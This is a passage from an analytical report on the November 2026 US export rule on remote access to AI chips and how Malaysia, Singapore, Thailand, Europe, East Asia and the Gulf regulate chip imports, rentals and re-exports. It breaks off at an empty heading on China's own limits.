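The licence requirement also appears not to cover chips in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a chip from a Texas warehouse to a Virginia data centre is none of these. If that reading is right, section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. American officials can at least question the company renting them out and demand its records, which they can't easily do in Johor, the Malaysian state with many of the country's data centres.

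To reach companies abroad that rent out chips, BIS relies partly on pressuring their governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List. These threats matter most to countries that want more American chips, including most countries with large data-centre industries. But a government can only stop evasion it can detect, and the customers in question have usually broken no local law.

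### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS's position on whether rentals before November 2026 were legal is unclear. They would have been legal if BIS had simply changed the law then, but Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese-owned companies remote access. The firm advises companies to assess their enforcement risk, which suggests that not everyone agrees the old contracts were lawful.

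Companies that rent out remote access to chips have a strong case that this was legal before the new rule. BIS had concluded in writing that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated that conclusion five years later. When it announced the new rule, BIS described it as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments, which implies that the two had been different. BIS also allowed 90 days to get a licence, which would be strange if the conduct were already illegal.

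BIS's best argument is probably that a Chinese-owned company renting chips could count as their real recipient under the 2023 licence requirement for such companies. Suppose a data centre ordered 10,000 chips because one Chinese company had asked for them, and this company chose the hardware, filled the whole building and controlled the machines. Although formally a tenant, the company would be close to being the buyer.

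The wording used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves room for this argument. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS described the 2023 requirement as covering exports "to" Chinese-owned entities. In the November rule, it describes the existing requirement as covering exports "for" them, which could include chips a landlord buys on a tenant's behalf. A court might not accept that this change of preposition creates a duty companies should have recognised in 2023.

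The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider that bought chips for many customers, some of whom turned out to be Chinese. The 2023 requirement, as BIS explained it in May, would have given that provider no reason to get a licence.

The May guidance did not require data centres with unlicensed chips to stop using them, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes. But if these data centres supply Chinese-owned companies above the threshold, under the new deadline they need a licence by 17 February, and applying for one means telling BIS about a project that it may consider illegal. An operator unsure of its position therefore has a reason to end the contract quietly.

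The rule has also drawn criticism because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who says they have never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Outside authorship doesn't make the rule invalid, but it may help explain why the rule is unclear on something as basic as whether to add customers together, and BIS will have to interpret it.

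### How much was being rented, and what has changed

There is no reliable public figure for how much computing power Chinese companies were renting abroad. They didn't need a licence to rent it, so BIS had no applications to count, and it gave no estimate when it announced the rule. BIS should get a first rough count from the applications that arrive by February, but this will cover only arrangements above the threshold whose operators choose to apply.

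The best indication so far is SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. If chips rent for $4 an hour each on three-year contracts, one chip would cost about $105,000 over the contract, and $12.58 billion would pay for about 120,000 chips. Both assumptions are only illustrative, and contracts half as long would double the number. Even so, Chinese companies were probably renting far more than scattered batches of a few hundred chips.

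The figure is not a measure of what China has lost. It combines cancelled business with delayed business, and some of the delayed contracts may go ahead once BIS grants licences. It also leaves out contracts that were already running and have continued. (SemiAnalysis separately estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, but those are shipments and not rentals.)

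Rental prices for the B300, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, fell within a week of the rule taking effect (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The chief executive of Liquid Compute says that Asian data centres are "trying to broker it into the US", meaning that they want American customers to rent the capacity. This is good evidence that Chinese demand mattered to these data centres, and that the rule began to affect that demand well before the February deadline. The chips are still running or available, and the next customers will pay less to rent them.

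In Malaysia, the concern is about data centres that have not been built yet. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Projects that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies may now be at risk, and investors and lenders are reassessing the sector. A developer that got a loan because it had a Chinese tenant must find another tenant or persuade BIS to license the first. It must also deal with the new licence requirement for shipping chips to Malaysia.

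Chinese developers have to decide which work to keep abroad. SemiAnalysis suggests that they may train their models in China and run them overseas. This would fit the American rules fairly well, since BIS is more willing to license H200s for use in China, and a company can split the work of serving users among sites that each stay below 12 million TPP. But training in China would require enough chips there, and the January policy caps how many Nvidia can sell.

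## Rules in Southeast Asia and Brazil

BIS can refuse to license a shipment of chips to Malaysia, but it can't send an officer into a Malaysian warehouse unless Malaysia agrees. The same is true in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, the other countries on its November 2026 list. What happens to chips after they arrive depends largely on local law and how much each government wants to help the United States.

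The table covers only local rules, so a shipment may need a US licence regardless of what is listed. A rule may exist where a cell is marked "not researched".

| Country | Licence to import AI chips? | Permit to send them onward? | Must data centres disclose customers? | Who enforces, and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No | Yes, for chips of US origin, since July 2025 | No | Trade ministry, with Customs; size of penalties not researched |
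| Singapore | Not researched | Singapore has a strategic-goods law; its coverage of AI chips not researched | Not researched | Police and Singapore Customs investigate; penalties not researched |
| Thailand | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Commerce Ministry classifies restricted goods; penalties not researched |
| Indonesia | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
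| Brazil | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Companies can import AI chips into Malaysia without a Malaysian licence, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). But on 14 July 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a Strategic Trade Permit, with immediate effect. The requirement also covers transshipment and transit, so it applies to chips that only pass through a Malaysian port or airport.

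The legal basis is section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on the country's Strategic Items List. Goods on the list need a permit, and AI chips were not on it. According to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before it ships an unlisted item if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the item or use it for a restricted activity.

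This is an awkward legal basis for a permit that is supposed to cover every shipment. Suppose a company in Penang sells 100 H100 servers to a buyer in Vietnam after checking the buyer and finding nothing wrong. MITI announced that all exports of these chips need a permit, but the company could argue that section 12 doesn't apply because it has no reason to suspect misuse. MITI could reply that its announcement put every exporter on notice that the chips are a diversion risk. I don't know which argument a Malaysian court would prefer. Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would settle the matter, because the company would then need a permit whether or not it suspected the buyer. MITI described the current permit as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add them.

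The announcement doesn't define "US origin" either. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and customs rules often assign origin by place of manufacture. MITI plainly meant to include Nvidia's chips, and officials will presumably read the term that way, but a defendant might argue that chips made in Taiwan aren't of US origin.

Thirty days is also a long time for cargo that is only changing planes, so shippers who comply will have to plan well ahead or use an airport in another country. If a shipper describes the servers as something else, Customs will find out only if an officer opens the crate or somebody later notices the chips are missing. The announcement includes a promise of "strict legal action" against offenders but no specific fine or prison term.

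### The customers Malaysia doesn't ask about

The permit doesn't apply to rentals, because the chips stay where they are. Malaysia also doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

Half of 1.4 gigawatts is 700 megawatts. An H100 in an AI supercomputer draws at least 1.25 kilowatts before cooling, so that could power at most about 560,000 of them:

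700,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts per chip = 560,000 chips

The true number is probably far lower. Mustaffa notes that Malaysian data centres also host social media and online shopping, so much of the capacity may run ordinary servers. "The Chinese market" may also include customers that are not Chinese-owned. But even a small part of the 700 megawatts could exceed the threshold in the new US rule on remote access, which is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. If one Chinese-owned company used 1% of the 700 megawatts for H100s, it could run about 5,600 of them, more than seven times the threshold.

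Nvidia requires more of these data centres than Malaysian law does. Teoh reports that Nvidia's cloud partners must provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Nvidia can relax these requirements whenever it likes, and the 49% limit is generous. If "services" means chips rented out, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit, though it might now need a US licence to do so.

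A reported case in Johor shows that a government can know where a data centre is without knowing who uses its chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a tenant in a data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, operated Nvidia chips there for the Chinese company Alibaba. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that denies helping anyone evade US controls. Malaysian regulations did not require YTL to tell the government about Alibaba.

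Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate a company that buys chips for its own use in a data centre. On this view, Malaysian law deals with whether the chips stay in the country. The US government also wants to know who uses them.

Johari announced the same day that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and how many graphics processing units (the type of chip that includes the H100) they would bring in. These disclosures would help enforce the exit permit. If an operator declared 10,000 chips and inspectors found 8,000, they would know to ask about the other 2,000.

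However, the list doesn't include customers. Under the law as Johari described it, Alibaba could rent every chip in a building through an intermediary, and the operator could truthfully disclose everything required without mentioning Alibaba. Malaysia could still add a requirement to disclose customers before passing any law.

Now would be a good time to do so, because Malaysia hasn't built most of its planned capacity. The government has approved 117 data-centre projects, some of them still under construction, and Mustaffa puts their maximum combined power demand at about 23.5 gigawatts. The 1.4 gigawatts is about 6% of that. Some of these projects will never open, but a disclosure rule that applied only to new sites could still cover most of the industry.

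### How Malaysia responded to the US rule

Two days after BIS announced its November rule, Johari said that Malaysian data centres should comply with it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) also quotes the minister as welcoming the "clear direction" that the rule would give investors. But Malaysia was also asking Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they affected data centres that provide services to third parties. The ministry planned to inform all 117 projects of the requirements once it had an official answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

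Malaysia has told companies to comply with American law, but that doesn't make it Malaysian law. If a data centre in Johor rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company without the required US licence, BIS can cut off the data centre's supply of chips, but nothing in Johari's remarks suggests that Malaysian police could charge anyone. In 2025, MITI similarly advised companies to meet their international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses", which was a warning about foreign penalties rather than Malaysian ones.

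Malaysia does have a law on re-exports, and the government has moved towards an investigation. On 10 November Johari said there was no credible evidence against Speedmatrix and no formal foreign request to investigate it. Three days later MITI said that it had not cleared the company and was checking with Customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again. On 19 November the deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that local authorities would review under domestic law whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into or routed through the country (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Johari still wanted evidence, including the manifests that exporters had submitted, before accusing anyone. Requiring evidence is reasonable for a prosecution, but a smuggler is unlikely to have listed the chips on a manifest.

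Malaysia went furthest after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November. The trade ministry, MITI, told the Malaysian Investment Development Authority to notify data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. An Entity List entry restricts the supply of items that fall under US export law, which does not normally cover data-centre space, so Malaysia asked its data centres to do more than the listing required.

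MITI also said it would act against anyone who had broken the law, but Mustaffa's account doesn't identify a law that a data centre would break by ignoring the notice. That may not matter much for these seven companies, since few lenders or suppliers will want to deal with a site that hosts them. The greater weakness is that the notice applies only to named companies. The same people could rent the same space through a new company, and unless the operator recognised them, nobody would have to tell the government who they were.

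### Chips billed to Singapore

Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of its global revenue from chip sales, yet only 1% of the chips are in use there. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, gives these figures, which are for 2025. If the average price was about the same everywhere, roughly 95% of the chips billed to Singapore went to other countries:

(22 − 1) ÷ 22 ≈ 0.95

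That is only approximate, because the first figure is a share of revenue and the second is a share of chips. But the gap is too large for this difference in measurement to explain.

Sales recorded to Singapore aren't in themselves evidence of smuggling. A company can buy servers through a Singapore office and have a factory in Taiwan send them straight to its data centre in Malaysia or Japan. Nvidia's accounts would then show a sale to Singapore even if everyone involved told the truth. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

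This also means that much of what people call transshipment through Singapore isn't strictly transshipment, because the goods never enter Singapore. Malaysia's permit applies to chips that pass through Malaysia. A similar permit in Singapore would miss most of the chips billed there, since Singapore Customs would have no shipment to inspect. To control those sales, Singapore would have to regulate the companies that arrange them, for instance by requiring Singapore buyers to report where their suppliers deliver the chips.

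Prime Minister Wong acknowledged on 24 November that Singapore does not have full information about where the chips end up (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

### What Singapore will enforce

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said at the same press conference, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that Singapore didn't want companies to use it to get around those controls, and that it was trying to work out a way for the United States to enforce them itself.

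Suppose, for example, that a Singapore company orders 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia and secretly plans to send them to China. Singapore will not punish the company merely for setting out to break American law. But to get the chips, the company will probably have to lie to its supplier about where they are going, and that lie may be a crime in Singapore. The police and Singapore Customs have taken this approach, investigating several companies' server purchases for possible false declarations and related offences.

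Singapore has more difficulty acting against a company that makes the sale without lying. Its own law on strategic goods could apply if it covers the chips and the type of sale. Otherwise the government can only express disapproval. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports a joint statement in which Singapore's trade and digital ministries said they "do not condone" companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, and would act against those who break Singapore's laws. Only the second commitment carries a penalty. Lawrence Wong has also promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to evade foreign controls, without explaining what that action would be if they had broken no local law.

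There is a reasonable case for Singapore's refusal to enforce another country's rules. BIS can add a country to its list or change a threshold without asking Singapore, so a government that promised to enforce whatever BIS wrote would be letting BIS decide part of its criminal law. Businesses trading in Singapore also want to know in advance which laws apply. They include about 6,000 US companies, according to the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, in AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

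If the United States has concerns about how a company in Singapore uses its chips, the Singaporean government will help American officials check. It did so in June 2025, when BIS officers visited Megaspeed to verify the goods, the documents and the company's compliance with the conditions on the goods' use.

The offer is valuable because BIS can't carry out such inspections without Singapore's agreement. But they can only cover chips that are in Singapore, which is about 1% of Nvidia's by the 2025 figures. Many more are billed there and delivered elsewhere. For those, Singapore can share company records and question directors, but someone in another country has to inspect the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong seems to make the same distinction. He expects the new US rule to have some manageable effect on the transshipment trade, and is more concerned about chips for companies and data centres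 in Singapore.

In return for its cooperation, Singapore wants what it calls "trusted access", meaning that its legitimate companies can keep getting advanced American chips. Teo discussed this on 17 November with Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of BIS. The two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements but have not announced any terms. An obvious bargain would be easier licences for companies that accept inspections, though BIS would have to decide whether it can learn enough about the chips' remote users by inspecting the chips.

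### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, first ordered an assessment of how much trade was at stake and sought talks with the United States about the criteria and exemptions. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business newspaper, quotes the minister's preliminary figures, which are that the chips in question make up 6–7% of Thailand's chip imports and that imports from the United States make up 0.7%. The minister took both to mean that the effect might be modest.

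Neither figure measures the rule's effect well. US law also covers Nvidia chips that go from Taiwan to Thailand without entering the United States, and Thai statistics might record those as imports from Taiwan. If a chip arrives inside a server, the statistics might not count it as a chip. Suphajee warned that import figures alone couldn't settle the question, because the rule also affects companies that rent out chips and serve customers in other countries.

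According to the minister, the Commerce Ministry's own job is to go through the product codes and decide which goods to prohibit and which ones companies must report. That could mean extra steps for Thai companies ordering chips from the United States. The job as described does not cover data centre customers.

Thai data centres may have to investigate their customers anyway to comply with the US rule. An unnamed industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects that they will need to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the computing power and whether the customer passes access on. The source gives the example of a customer that rents chips in Thailand and makes them available to a user in a restricted country. Checking for this would require new systems and staff who know foreign regulations. A large cloud company can spread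 that cost over many customers, but a small Thai one could find it a serious burden. The source also expects Chinese cloud companies in Thailand to consider Chinese-made chips, which the US rule doesn't cover if their makers used no American technology.

Indonesia's communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, said on 27 November that the government had prepared three measures in response to the US controls, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). By 1 December the United States was saying it was ready to cooperate with Indonesia on secure AI exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). That statement is not an agreement, and Indonesian buyers still fall under the licence requirement.

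Brazil is the only country on the BIS list that is not in Southeast Asia. A company sending H100s to São Paulo should assume that the US requirement applies and check Brazilian law separately.

### Where the rules leave openings

Malaysia's and Singapore's public statements about their rules show how a buyer who was refused AI computing power could exploit gaps in both countries' rules together. US law now covers part of each gap.

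| Combination | What a refused buyer could try | What US law does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Free import and undisclosed tenants in Malaysia | Rent chips through a local company | Requires a licence to supply the data centre, if the supplier knows that Chinese-owned use will exceed 12 million TPP |
| Free import and a permit only on exit | Have a Malaysian company buy chips, then smuggle them out | Requires a licence for most non-American buyers, and another for re-export to China |
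| Billing in Singapore and delivery elsewhere | Order through a Singapore company for a site in a third country | Requires a licence if the destination or the buyer's true parent calls for one |

Undisclosed tenants are the most serious problem, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without anyone breaking Malaysian law. A Malaysian law requiring every data centre to report its customers and how many chips each customer uses could also catch a company that splits its order among data centres to keep each part below the US threshold. For example, MITI could add up ten contracts for 700 H100s each and find 7,000 chips going to one company.

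MITI would then have to decide how to respond, since the rentals might be legal in both countries. If the company had spread the rentals over ten countries, Malaysia would see only the 700 chips located there.

There is a particular gap in monitoring at American-owned data centres in Malaysia, which can receive chips without a US licence as long as the shipper reports to BIS. Those reports cover shipments, not tenants. Malaysia's proposed law would give MITI a count of the same chips, so both governments could know exactly how many chips were in a building without either having a list of who rents them.

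Removing chips without the exit permit is illegal, but inspectors can only notice that chips are missing if they know how many there should be. MITI already makes verification visits to data centres, but for now it has to compare what it finds with customs declarations, which may describe a shipment as "servers" without giving the model or number of chips inside. Either an import licence or the register of chips that Johari proposed would fix this. The register would be less trouble for honest companies because they wouldn't have to wait for approval.

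The third opening arises when two countries each hold half of the evidence. When a Singapore company buys chips for delivery to Malaysia, Singapore can investigate the company's ownership and funding, and Malaysia can inspect the chips. An inspection of the data centre may not reveal that the company is a front for a Chinese buyer, and a review of its accounts may not reveal that somebody has removed the chips. To detect either problem, the two governments would have to compare the sale with the delivery, and Singapore would first have to know that the chips had gone to Malaysia.

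## Rules in Europe, East Asia, the Gulf and China

A Malaysian company has needed a US licence to receive H100s since 19 November 2026, but a German or Japanese company still doesn't. Resellers who find Southeast Asia harder to operate in can try other countries, where what they can do depends partly on local rules.

The table shows the American rules for a locally owned company that orders 1,000 H100s. The UAE rows are based on BIS's July 2026 terms for the country, assuming BIS kept them when it rewrote the licensing rules in November.

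| Buyer | US licence for the shipment? |
|---|---|
| A company in Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan | No |
| G42 or Core42, two AI companies in the United Arab Emirates | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Another private company in the UAE | Yes, unless BIS has approved it |
| A company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| A company in China | Yes |

A "no" becomes a "yes" if the buyer has a Chinese parent, or if the seller knows the chips will supply Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP.

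### Europe's common list and national licences

The European Union controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under a 2021 regulation. Member states share one list of controlled goods, and in 2025 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips to it. National authorities, not the Commission, issue the licences, so a reseller in Munich applies to the German authority and one in Rotterdam applies to the Dutch authority.

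A company refused a licence in Germany might try again through a Dutch subsidiary. Under the EU's 2021 regulation, an authority that is about to license essentially the same sale that another member state refused must consult that state first, but it can still approve the sale. This consultation happens only if someone applies for a licence, so it doesn't cover sales that the seller decided didn't need one.

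Member states can control goods that are not on the common list. The Netherlands did this in 2023 by requiring export licences for some of ASML's lithography machines. In 2024 it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had been licensing, so ASML now had to apply to the Dutch government for those licences. The UK has run its own list since it left the EU, and in 2024 it added controls on some semiconductor and quantum technologies.

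Neither the EU's 2021 regulation nor the UK's 2024 additions required a licence just to rent out a chip. The EU counts sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically as an export, but a company can rent H100s in Frankfurt without receiving either. European authorities may be able to stop some military work under separate rules on technical assistance. Governments revise these laws often, so providers should check the current national rules.

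Suppose a Frankfurt data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned company. The chips total about 15.8 million TPP, so their supplier needs a US licence if it knows about the rental. The German export authority would probably have no reason to hear about it.

European governments do know a good deal about the building. An EU directive from 2023 makes data centres report their energy performance if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. In H100s, that is:

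500 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts per chip = 400 H100s

The US remote-access rule starts to apply at 758 H100s, which would draw about 950 kilowatts. Any single European site with that many H100s would therefore use enough power to have to file an energy report. These reports don't name tenants, and the EU's AI Act, which has its own threshold for large training runs, places its duties on model developers rather than data centre operators. Adding a question about large customers to the form operators already fill in would be much easier than creating a new register, which Malaysia is considering.

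### The suppliers in East Asia

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply goods that advanced chips depend on, so each could restrict China's supply without American help. In practice they have followed the United States at different speeds, mostly with controls on chipmaking equipment and on particular Chinese companies.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, nine months after the first broad US controls. The rule didn't name China, but it left China out of the 42 countries and regions eligible for simpler licensing. Japanese equipment makers therefore had to apply for a licence for each sale to a Chinese customer, but usually not for sales to American customers.

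Taiwan moved more slowly. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020 because of a US rule, but Taiwan didn't add Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own list of restricted buyers until June 2025. For nearly five years, a Taiwanese company that supplied Huawei could have broken US law without breaking Taiwanese law, provided that the goods weren't on Taiwan's control list. The listing lets Taiwanese prosecutors investigate such sales under Taiwanese law, and unlike BIS, they can search offices in Taiwan.

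South Korea's leverage comes from making memory chips. In December 2024 BIS began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory going to China, including memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. This didn't require a new Korean law. Both companies also run large memory factories in China that use American equipment, so they have a lot to lose by ignoring BIS.

The US presumption about advanced chips leaving foundries also applies to companies in East Asia. A Taiwanese packaging company that doubts a customer's paperwork has to satisfy BIS, whatever Taiwanese law requires.

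This works as long as the companies fear losing American business and the US government wants the controls. If either changed, local law would matter more. If BIS relaxed its rules, a government that relies on them would have no licence requirement of its own, whereas Japan's equipment controls would stay in force.

None of these measures deals with renting. If a Chinese company rents H100s in Tokyo, the restriction comes from the US rule.

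### How the Gulf got its chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia got their chips by negotiating with the US government separately for each buyer. The main buyers are G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

An early deal in 2024 let Microsoft send advanced chips to the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to bar anyone on the Entity List, and personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, from the facility, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). G42 also had to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the think tank CEPA.

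On a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump announced much larger plans, but licences came slowly. That October, the United States approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* calls this a setback for the UAE, which wanted chips for its own company. G42 and Humain got their approvals on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

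That was far less than either company wanted. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and that Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. G42 therefore got about a third of one year's request, and Humain got about 6% of its total. The same article estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the 5-gigawatt campus that G42 describes in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* would need 1.75 million:

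5,000 megawatts ÷ 100 megawatts × 35,000 chips = 1,750,000 chips

Deliveries were slower still. Only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July 2026.

BIS then moved the UAE into a group of close American partners through its rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July. The rule kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted a list of approved recipients.

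| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced chips under the July rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence |
| Eight US companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence, which BIS intends to review favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list |

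A company applies to BIS to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

Just Security calls the result "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is fair for now, but G42's access could end on 6 April 2027. If G42 and Core42 haven't become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status. Even if they have, their approval expires that day under the Federal Register text unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so BIS still has some leverage over them.

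The exemption also applies only if "all end users" are approved, and the rule doesn't specify whether a company that rents chips from G42 counts as an end user. If it does, G42 could serve almost nobody except the UAE government and a few American companies. BIS presumably didn't intend that, since G42's business includes renting out computing power.

Saudi Arabia did not get this upgrade, so Humain still needs licences. In October 2026 the company announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 350 chips per megawatt, that is about 29,000 GB300s, including 17,500 for the customer.

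### Who checks the Gulf's promises

The Commerce Department made the 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned BIS to monitor them, but it didn't publish them. The Middle East Institute, an American think tank, argued in January 2026 that the department should publish the requirements so that other countries seeking chips would know what they had to do. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the conditions were strict.

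Most of the public detail comes from G42. The company runs its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, where it controls who can enter the building or log in, screens staff, logs activity continuously, and keeps the chips separate from its other systems. G42 says in a statement carried by AAP that the arrangement has approval under BIS guidelines. It has also announced a system that would confirm where each chip is and keep cryptographic records of how customers use it. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* says the company intends to build this system (Pax Silica is a US-led group on chip supply chains).

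Saudi Arabia also negotiated over American oversight of the chips inside Saudi sites, and the agreement aims to confine them to uses approved in advance, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. Limits on use are harder to check than limits on location, because an inspector can count 35,000 chips but has to examine the customers' work to know whether a model is for hospital records or for drones.

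In both countries, the company that wants more chips also produces much of the evidence that it is following the rules. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can inspect sites and work with local authorities. But CEPA describes the agency as understaffed and underfunded, so it would have trouble checking that evidence closely.

The July rule then weakened the arrangement for G42, because BIS had attached the conditions to licences that G42 no longer needs. G42 may keep its security system anyway, since it wants its status renewed in April. Just Security warned in August that the rule had also removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE.

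In November BIS closed much of that gap by putting the new remote-access control in part 744 of the export regulations, where licence requirements depend on who will use a product and for what. Under the Federal Register text, approved status does not override those requirements, so the control covers chips for G42 as it does chips for any other data centre.

### Is a deal better than a rule?

The best argument for dealing with buyers individually is that BIS can ask more of them. No general export rule would have made G42 drop its Chinese suppliers, but G42 did so in 2024 to get American chips. Negotiation can also produce inspections, staff screening and limits on use that would be excessive for an ordinary German company.

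Supporters also argue that refusing the Gulf would help China. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that the Trump administration has said blanket restrictions could push partners towards Chinese suppliers. The Middle East Institute argues more broadly that the United States will keep its lead by adding as much computing power as possible, including in partner countries. This holds only if the United States and its partners are the ones using that computing power, which depends on the same customer checks that critics doubt.

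In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the July upgrade on military grounds, citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its help in the operation against Iran. Core42 says the upgrade will strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026), but Core42 is one of the main beneficiaries, so its endorsement is weak evidence.

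The UAE's record also gives export officials reason to worry. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate there, and a source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China ran through the UAE as well as Malaysia and Singapore, according to KSL. BIS put Malaysia and Singapore on its November list because of the risk of diversion, but it had given the UAE better terms four months earlier. The difference may reflect better Emirati controls, which BIS praises in the July rule, or a better negotiating position, but BIS has published too little to tell which.

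Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the July upgrade, and no visible concession on its relations with China. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors. This would give American courts more power over the company's owners and executives, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

The 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase led to the approvals, but because the licence conditions are secret, the public can't check whether BIS decided on security grounds.

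Just Security also expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for what the UAE got, and each new exemption would make the next harder to refuse. The chips are in a war zone, where Iranian missiles and drones have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. When the Just Security article appeared in August, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

A deal seems a good way to get a buyer that badly wants chips to accept strict conditions, but it seems to do little to keep those conditions in place afterwards. The April 2027 deadline is the first real test of whether they last. If BIS renews G42's status without publishing any conditions, it will have given up most of the advantage of negotiating.

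### China's own limits

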